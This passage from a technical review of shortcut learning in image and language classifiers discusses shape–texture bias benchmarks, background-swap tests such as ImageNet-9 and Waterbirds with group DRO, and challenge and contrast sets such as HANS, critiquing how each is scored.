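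Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows one cue at a time. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 images for each. For a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, avoiding its outline, and rearranges them.

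The score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking of 1,000 answers. If rᵢ is that position for image i, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

An image scores 1 if the model ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. The scores are then averaged, so three images with the correct category in first, second and fourth place would give (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculate this average separately for shape and texture, which gives a shape sensitivity and a texture sensitivity. They define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

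The new images are much easier to recognise. The convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on shape and 63% on texture, even with all 1,000 categories available. Agreement among 66 people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The human comparison somewhat favours the new images, since it's easier to name a single cue than both cues in a blend. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the conflict images to 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost even.

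But the two preference figures measure different things. REFINED-BIAS never shows a shape and a texture in the same image, so it can't test which one a network would follow when they conflict. A network equally sensitive to both could still follow texture every time. The measured balance between shape and texture also depends on the choice of categories, because the benchmark uses ten chosen for their recognisable shapes and ten for their recognisable textures. Kim and colleagues report that results became mixed when they included less distinctive categories.

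Kim and colleagues support their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, by showing that it detects the expected effects of different training methods. For example, it shows a higher shape preference in networks whose training was designed to encourage the use of shape (p = 0.018), while the original test shows no significant change (p = 0.181). This is useful evidence, but it depends on the training having worked as intended. That is more doubtful for adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. After such training, the original test shows a large rise in shape preference and REFINED-BIAS shows none. Kim and colleagues treat the rise as an error because adversarial training does not aim to change the use of shape, but it might do so anyway.

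It is therefore best to report sensitivity alongside preference. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more sensitive to shape tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, as did those more sensitive to texture. A single ratio can't show that a network has become more sensitive to both.

### Local contours and global shape

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) defends the original conclusion but criticizes the original images. Kayyam objects that Geirhos and colleagues put texture in the background and that Burgert and colleagues left traces of the cues they meant to remove. Kayyam's own experiment uses images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing one object that varies randomly in size and position. In training, the object is always either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled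 with dots, so shape or texture alone is enough to learn the task.

Kayyam trained several kinds of network on 5,000 such images and tested them with the usual pairings, with the pairings reversed, with texture alone and with shape alone. The networks got nearly all answers right with the usual pairings, and answered according to texture when the pairings were reversed. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the removal test agreed. Textured versions of two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, gave similar results.

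This is good evidence that a preference for texture can arise when both cues predict the label perfectly and the background is plain. The texture-alone condition is less well controlled. To avoid revealing a shape, Kayyam filled the entire image with the texture, which therefore covered a larger area than in training. Wolff and Wolff's results suggest that the larger area could strengthen the texture cue. Kayyam acknowledges that removing texture while keeping shape is much easier than the reverse.

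The experiment gives weaker support to Kayyam's further claim that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels first. The experiment included a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in tendency to process neighbouring pixels together. It too was more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments on stylised images, changing the training data had also reversed ResNet-50's bias. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour without changing the underlying mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change again.

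Kayyam and Burgert mean different things by "shape", so they disagree less about the networks than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues include the overall outline of an object and the contours of its parts. Kayyam means the global arrangement, and the abstract of *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* attributes most evidence of shape bias to reliance on "local fragments". A network that recognises a bicycle from a piece of its wheel uses shape in Burgert's sense but not in Kayyam's.

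Geirhos and colleagues define texture differently again, counting an image of many bottles side by side as a texture even though each bottle has a contour. If a network answers "bottle" because it detects the curve of a bottle's neck in such a texture, their test counts that as a texture answer. Burgert and colleagues would call the same curve local shape. Some of the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues measured could therefore be reliance on local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition.

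Burgert's results are compatible with Kayyam's view of global shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when photographs were cut into nine large pieces and shuffled, so the overall arrangement was not essential for most photographs. People kept 96.5% of theirs, even though they can perceive global shape. A single piece often shows enough of a dog to recognise it. The test therefore measures how much a network relies on global shape when other cues remain. Testing whether the network is sensitive to global shape requires images in which the parts alone are not enough to identify the object.

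### Changing the prompt

For some systems, preference varies even when the weights and the images stay the same. A vision-language model combines an image-processing network with a language model, so a user can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested a range of these models, including GPT-4V, on the original conflict images. With a neutral question and a list of the 16 categories, the models' shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

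They then explicitly asked the models to identify the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for wordings that would push the score further. Prompts alone moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. Requests for texture usually had a larger effect than requests for shape, perhaps because the models already tended towards shape. Synonyms for "shape" and "texture" also had some effect, which suggests that the models were responding to meaning and not just to the specific words.

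The search optimised the prompts on the test images, so the range may be smaller on other images. Even the best prompts did not make any model answer entirely by one cue. People show a similar limit. Gavrikov and colleagues note that in an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, human shape bias fell only to about 70% when participants were told to ignore shape.

The models' individual answers gave little sign of this flexibility. In three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect, almost all the probability usually went to one option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most probable option did not match the conflicting cue in 70.7% of cases. A tester who saw only these confident answers might conclude that the model had no access to the other cue, yet a different prompt could lead it to answer by that cue. A vision-language model's score therefore reflects both its weights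 and the prompt.

### What to report with the score

A study of shape bias should report how often, across all conflict images, the answer matches the shape, the texture or neither. In Wolff and Wolff's experiment, these figures show that whitening the background greatly increased the number of shape answers, whereas the final reduction in size mostly produced failures. The study should also state which answers were possible and, where relevant, the exact prompt or instructions.

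The tester needs to measure cue strength separately from the shape-bias score, both before and after blending the cues. The tester can ask people to name each cue in the blended image and test the network on each cue alone. If people and networks differ in how well they recognise the cues, the difference in their preferences has more than one explanation.

The most informative approach is to vary the strength of the cues and report the result at each level, as Tartaglini, Vong and Lake did by fading the background. A preference for texture that holds across a wide range of strengths is good evidence about the network. If the preference reverses when the background turns white, as it did for ResNet-50, the score at any one setting depends as much on the images as on the network.

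## Background swaps and worst-group accuracy

Style transfer blends shape and texture into the same surface, so strengthening one cue can weaken the other. An object and its background, however, occupy different parts of a picture, so an experimenter can replace the background without changing the object. Two benchmarks built this way have shaped most of the later work. ImageNet-9 measures how much accuracy a network loses on average when the background stops matching the object. Waterbirds measures accuracy on the combination of object and background that the network classifies worst. It also includes training data in which the experimenters set how often object and background match.

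### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped many of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The researchers kept only photographs in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn exactly one rectangle around an object, then used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the object's outline. They also checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of its original background.

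They made seven altered versions of the images:

| Version | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mixed-Same** | Kept | From an image of the same class |
| **Mixed-Rand** | Kept | From an image of a randomly chosen class |
| **Mixed-Next** | Kept | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |
| **Only-FG** | Kept | Black |
| **No-FG** | Blacked out along its outline | Kept |
| **Only-BG-B** | Blacked out as a rectangle | Kept |
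| **Only-BG-T** | Covered with a repeated strip of background | Kept |

Mixed-Rand places each object on a background from a randomly chosen class, so the background is uninformative. Mixed-Next takes the background from the next class in a fixed order, so it is informative but points to the wrong class. If the order runs dog, bird, vehicle, every dog appears on a background from a bird image.

The last three versions contain only backgrounds, yet ResNet-50s trained on them correctly classified 42–49% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. The size of the hole where the object was removed may have helped a little, because large objects leave large holes. A network trained on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the images with rectangular holes.

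### The background gap

Those networks had little except the background to learn from. To find out whether a normally trained network uses the background, a tester could compare its accuracy on the original photographs with its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. But the Mixed-Rand images differ from photographs in other ways too. The cut-outs can have rough edges, and some carry traces of their old surroundings. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, but their backgrounds still suit the object, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the cost of pasting:

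background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The gap is 14.3 points (89.9% − 75.6%) for a ResNet-50 trained on a larger collection of photographs from the nine classes, and 6.0 points (82.3% − 76.3%) for one trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **ImageNet** | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 points | 6.0 points |
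| **Nine classes** | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 points | 14.3 points |

Without the control, the two networks would seem to depend on backgrounds almost equally. Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why the networks' gaps differ. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it, so they left the question open.

Mixed-Same is itself an imperfect control because it matches backgrounds only at the level of the nine classes, and "dog" alone covers 116 ImageNet categories. A sled dog photographed on snow may end up on a sofa from a photo of a terrier. A network that had learned to associate snow with sled dogs would lose that cue in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the gap between them would not reflect its reliance on snow. This may matter more for the network trained on ImageNet, which had to learn the fine categories.

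Later studies use the benchmark in slightly different ways. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) converts ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the nine classes by adding up the probabilities within each class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images in pairs that show the same cut-out in the same position, so that only the background differs.

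Some studies still report the drop in accuracy from the original photographs, which can change the ranking of models. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduces a method for training image encoders on captioned pictures and compares it with an established one, SigLIP. From the original images to Mixed-Rand, LeVLJEPA lost 17.2 points and SigLIP 18.1, which favours LeVLJEPA. But they lost 6.0 and 7.0 points on Mixed-Same, so their background gaps are 11.3 and 11.1, which very slightly favours SigLIP. Differences this small hardly separate the two methods, but LeVLJEPA's apparent advantage came from its smaller loss on Mixed-Same, which the background gap excludes.

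The same problem affects a well-known claim by Xiao and colleagues that their network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted every image that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand, so some of these errors must come from the pasting. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the original images, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so more than a third of the total drop had already occurred on Mixed-Same.

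Training on Mixed-Rand images nearly eliminated the gap. A network trained this way scored between 71% and 72% on all three mixed versions, but only 73.2% on the original photographs, 12.7 points below the network trained on originals. Part of that drop is probably due to the loss of a useful cue, and part may be because pasted images make worse training data. A network trained on Mixed-Next scored 8.2% on tiled backgrounds, below the 11% expected from guessing, presumably because it had learned to predict the class before the one the background suggested.

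More accurate networks were generally better at exploiting backgrounds and less easily misled by them. Of five ImageNet-trained networks, the least accurate scored 15.7% on tiled backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points, though one of the networks in between scored only 11.9% on the backgrounds. The trend still shows that a network can become more sensitive to a cue yet rely on it less, as long as its recognition of the object improves faster.

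### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

The gap is an average over random backgrounds, and some backgrounds lower accuracy far more than others. Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make a network output the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of the objects. This is a worst-case figure, because an object counts even if only one of the many backgrounds tried has this effect. The most effective insect background made the network output "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, but most insect backgrounds did so much less often.

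A search like this finds a different background for each object and network, so it can't show whether some combinations are hard in general. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested this with eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. A pairing assigns each kind of object its own kind of background, such as trucks on sea, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers in half, used one half to find the hardest pairing, and tested the other half on it.

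On new photographs, the held-out classifiers averaged 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and kept only the 14 held-out classifiers whose number of correct answers hardly changed. This is a stricter check on pasting than Mixed-Same because it doesn't replace the background. The new photographs were also essential, because although the drop was slightly larger on the photographs used for the search, at 7.4 points, Li found it too uncertain to count as evidence after allowing for the number of pairings searched.

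Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea, account for most of the drop. When Li removed these objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining combination still lowered accuracy, but the effect was too uncertain to meet the study's criterion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that different classifiers share a few weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they share a general pattern.

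### Backgrounds at increasing distance from the object

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching the object or not, although a fish on a background from a bird photograph may be less odd than a fish on one from a vehicle photograph. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced this division with a scale. They cut objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with an image-generating program, checking each result by eye. This gave them 1,137 empty scenes and a library of 12,321 objects in 918 categories.

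To measure how far apart two categories are, they used the last layer of trained classifiers. This layer holds a list of weights for each category, and it scores an image by comparing the image's internal representation with each list. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for categories i and j, their distance is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distance is near 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. The averages look sensible, since the nearest neighbours of "hen" include other birds and those of "holster" include weapons. For each empty scene, they then ranked the categories by their distance from the object originally in it.

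Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from the whole range of ranks into 260 of the scenes, at random positions and sizes, and showed the resulting 953,862 images to 35 models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance for every model. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest 25 ranks than for the nearest 25, with an average drop of 14.5. Pasting alone can't produce the trend, because every image in this comparison contains a pasted object, but differences in the pasted objects could, for example if distant ones happened to be smaller or more crudely cut. They checked 18 such properties and found almost no correlation with distance. After they adjusted for position, size and the difficulty of each scene and cut-out, a drop of 9.9 points remained.

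Another worry is that the test is circular, because eight of the 35 models helped define the distances. But the 21 models from unrelated families also lost 13.3 points on average. The drop was smaller but still clear (8.1 and 10.2 points) when the experimenters derived the distances from two networks that had learned their visual features without labels and used labels only to train a simple classifier on top.

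The steady decline in accuracy depends on measuring distance as a classifier's last layer encodes it, so the word "semantic" in the paper's subtitle needs some care. When Bersch and colleagues instead counted the steps between two categories in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose again. It followed the same U-shape when they measured how similar the categories' pictures look. Nobody has yet compared the last-layer measure with human judgements of what belongs where.

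The decline in accuracy with distance is also an average over scenes, and in 76 of the 260 scenes accuracy tended to rise instead. Accuracy mostly fell in natural scenes such as sea or forest, while increases were more common in rooms, roads and other human environments. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about which objects belong in them, but they did not test this.

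### Dividing a dataset into groups

None of these experiments controls how often objects and backgrounds matched during training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to control this. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

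A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups the same way for two existing datasets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences). The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "never" and "nobody", so negation is a shortcut.

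| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Waterbirds** | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| **CelebA** | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| **MultiNLI** | Entailed, neutral or contradictory | Negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word |

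Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group:

worst-group accuracy = min_g (correct answers in group g / test examples in group g)

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, and for a language model on MultiNLI they were 82.5% and 65.7%.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds is so high partly because of how Sagawa and colleagues calculate it. Their test set splits landbirds and waterbirds each evenly between the two backgrounds, but they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network could misclassify every waterbird on land in the test set and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

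A low worst-group score can have causes other than reliance on the background. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, and a network that defaults to "landbird" when the image is ambiguous would also do badly on waterbirds on land. Comparing accuracy on waterbirds on land with accuracy on waterbirds on water is more informative, because the bias towards "landbird" affects both. The problem is harder in CelebA, which has no swapped images. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, lighting or many other ways, and the score can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of sex.

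### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues wanted a training method that would raise the worst-group score. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 images out of 4,795 contribute very little. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

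Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws an example from some group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a small step size. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to about 0.54 and 0.46. Weight keeps shifting towards the harder group until its loss comes down.

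When the rest of the training was standard, this left the worst-group score on CelebA at 41.1% and raised it on MultiNLI only from 65.7% to 66.4%. A large network can fit practically every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and the maximum over groups is as small as the average. Ordinary training had already reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group's training examples in all three datasets, and the failure appeared only on new examples.

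The remedy was regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large weights and, separately, stopped training early, after one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
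| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Standard settings** | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| **Strong weight penalty** | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | No improvement |
| **Early stopping** | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on the image datasets. A network that can't fit every training example can still keep its average accuracy high by getting a tiny group wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The paper describes group DRO without strong regularisation as no better than ordinary training, although it was already 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

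Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant chosen by experiment. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

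A much simpler method is to sample equally often from every group during training, which gives the rare groups more weight. This achieves most of group DRO's improvement on Waterbirds but none of it on MultiNLI. After a search over settings for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, and group DRO reached 77.7%.

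### Naming the shortcut and finding counterexamples

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone must suspect the shortcut in advance and label the data for it. To test how exact the labels must be, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the attribute "male". They substituted "wearing lipstick" and added four distracting attributes, such as "smiling", which together with hair colour made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. A rough guess can therefore be good enough, but lipstick is closely related to sex in these photographs, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody's guess is close to the real shortcut.

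Many later methods try to find the groups automatically, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies several well-known ones as needing group labels for the validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings. These labels can improve worst-group accuracy substantially. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) chose when to stop training by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Group DRO then scored 82.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, about nine points below the result of Sagawa and colleagues, who had used worst-group accuracy to make that choice. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

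The training data must also contain some counterexamples to the shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set, leaving only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%, below the 33.4% of ordinary training. The background now predicts every training label, so reweighting the two remaining groups does not penalize the network for relying on it. The accuracy of a method that retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups fell from 90.7% to 15.1%.

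Roder and Schweighofer's own method supplies the missing counterexamples by swapping backgrounds during training. They roughly marked the birds in 287 images, trained a small network to find the birds in the rest, and pasted the cut-out birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was about 92% without any original counterexamples. Like Mixed-Rand training, the swap doesn't need group labels for each image, but the designers still had to know that the background was the problem.

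Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose models that had never trained on Waterbirds. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model prompted to ignore the background, scored 70.6%. But CLIP was right only 60.0% of the time overall on a task with two possible answers. It may have had trouble with the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", so its worst-group score is poor evidence of how much it relies on backgrounds.

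### Small groups and wrong labels

The rare groups are also small in the test data. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a score of 41.1% means 74 correct answers, and even a score near 90% has a margin of error of more than four points either way. Such a small group may also be unrepresentative. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do. Group DRO's worst-group score fell from 89.3% to 59.8%.

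Group DRO prepares a network for any mixture of the groups, but it assumes that each group looks the same as in training. Jo and colleagues extend it to allow for changes within a group as well. During training, their method shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that most increases the loss, and it allows larger shifts for smaller groups. This raised the score on the blond men with glasses to 72.1%, still 18 points below the method's score on the original test.

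They ran a similar test on Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. Group DRO scored 91.7%, higher than its 90.6% on the supposedly easier original. The cause was an error in the dataset. Three landbirds, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, are labelled "waterbird", so a network that correctly identifies them as landbirds is marked wrong. All three names contain the letters "tern", a seabird on the list of waterbirds, so the labels may have come from a careless text search.

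With the labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original version, so the change of species did lower its score by a few points. The correction alone raised its score by 3.5 points. In Jo and colleagues' comparison on the uncorrected data, five methods that use group labels scored between 89.2% and 90.8%, a range of 1.6 points, which is less than half the gain from correcting the labels. Small differences between published results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

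Balancing the groups is only part of making training data useful against a shortcut, because the choice of examples within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes experiments with small subsets of the Waterbirds training images, with the number of images from each group held fixed. Training on easy examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0%, while training on difficult ones gave 52.2%, about the same as random selection.

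### Whether the benchmarks agree

Scores for the same method vary a great deal with the setup. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for ordinary training in its experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA. That study retrained only the last layer and pooled its evaluation data, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

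Rankings of methods also vary across benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 training methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly.

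To decide which benchmarks pose similar problems, they measure how much harm the shortcut does:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model) ]

Both models have the same design, but the reweighted one's training gives small groups more influence. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, as one would expect when the shortcut was the main obstacle. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.15 for MultiNLI. Reweighting therefore didn't help on MultiNLI, which fits the poor result of equal sampling.

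Waterbirds and CelebA met all three requirements. MultiNLI failed the third because its agreement with other benchmarks was unrelated to how similar their values of K were. A benchmark made from ImageNet-9 failed all three, but it contains only the original photographs. Without swapped backgrounds, it has few mismatched pictures, and accuracy hardly differed between its groups. The result is not evidence against the background gap, which Bell and colleagues did not test. They recommend that anyone choosing a training method estimate K on their own data and consult the benchmark with the closest value.

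## Challenge sets and contrast sets for language

The same few words in a sentence often carry both the meaning and the shortcut, so a tester can't replace the shortcut separately, as one might swap the background of an image. The tester has to write new text, either from scratch for a challenge set or by editing an existing example for a contrast set.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

MultiNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, contains another shortcut besides negation words. A pair of sentences is labeled "entailment" if the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers often ignore the meaning and answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In the training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it.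 Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise alone, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get these right by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule to other pairs.

The sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can get this right by understanding the grammar or by only comparing words. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the second no longer follows, even though all its words still appear in the first.

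McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS from such pairs. It covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions. In subsequence pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In constituent pairs, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000.

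They also tried to rule out other explanations for a low score. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. For each construction in the test, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data.

They trained four models on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, which had already learned from a large body of general text, and it scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, its accuracy was:

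| Kind of pair | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **General overlap** | 95% | 16% |
| **Subsequence** | 99% | 4% |
| **Constituent** | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time rather than guessing, so its overall score is close to chance (about 55%), as with the background rule on evenly mixed pictures. In 2026, *UNMASK* reported that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% (give or take 9.8 points) on the general overlap pairs where the rule fails. The second score is the evidence of a shortcut. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives only an overall score, 52.3%, for Gemma 3 1B, a small recent language model. That score could mean that the model relies on overlap or that it can't do the task at all.

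BERT did not apply the overlap rule to every pair. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. People also found HANS fairly hard, with online workers averaging 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so overlap doesn't seem to explain their mistakes.

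McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six cells. To find out what it had learned, they repeated the training with some templates left out. On the omitted templates, BERT scored 100% for subject–object swaps but 0% for passives whose correct answer was "entailment". The added data still contained passives with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means no entailment. The researchers also tested BERT on another group's sentences comparing two things. Where the overlap rule fails, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

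Developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting such tests. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that GPT-3 was the only major release to include a natural language inference benchmark. They ran HANS on six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The models did poorly without a worked example in the prompt and much better with one, so some of the failures may have come from the unfamiliar task format rather than an overlap shortcut.

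### Testing around an existing example

The researchers who built HANS first had to suspect a particular shortcut, but many datasets contain others that nobody has noticed. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset in which "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment pairs, although the words have no special connection with entailment. They propose starting from ordinary test examples and making small edits that change the correct answer. These edits leave most of the original wording in place, including any shortcuts the editor has missed, so a model that relies on one of them will tend to repeat its old answer.

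The original example is the pivot, x. If d(x, x′) measures how different another input x′ is from the pivot, the local decision boundary around x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label of x′ and ε is a small distance. Despite its name, this "boundary" is a collection of nearby inputs with their correct labels. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from it, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the pivot's label. If ŷ(x′) is the model's answer, the model passes the set when

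ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Contrast consistency is the share of sets that the model passes. In their experiments, Gardner and colleagues also required the model to answer the pivot correctly.

They give no formula for d and leave an expert to decide which edits are small, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while replacing ten may leave that meaning unchanged.

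One of their pivots is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the task is to decide which event came first. The correct answer is that she was picked first. Replacing "once" with "before" changes the answer. Another edit, "Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression", reverses the order in which the sentence mentions the events but leaves the answer the same.

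Suppose a model has learned that the event mentioned first happened first if the sentence contains "before", and happened second otherwise. It gets the pivot and the "before" edit right but the reordered sentence wrong, so it fails the set. An edit that doesn't change the correct answer can therefore be useful too.

### Reading a consistency score

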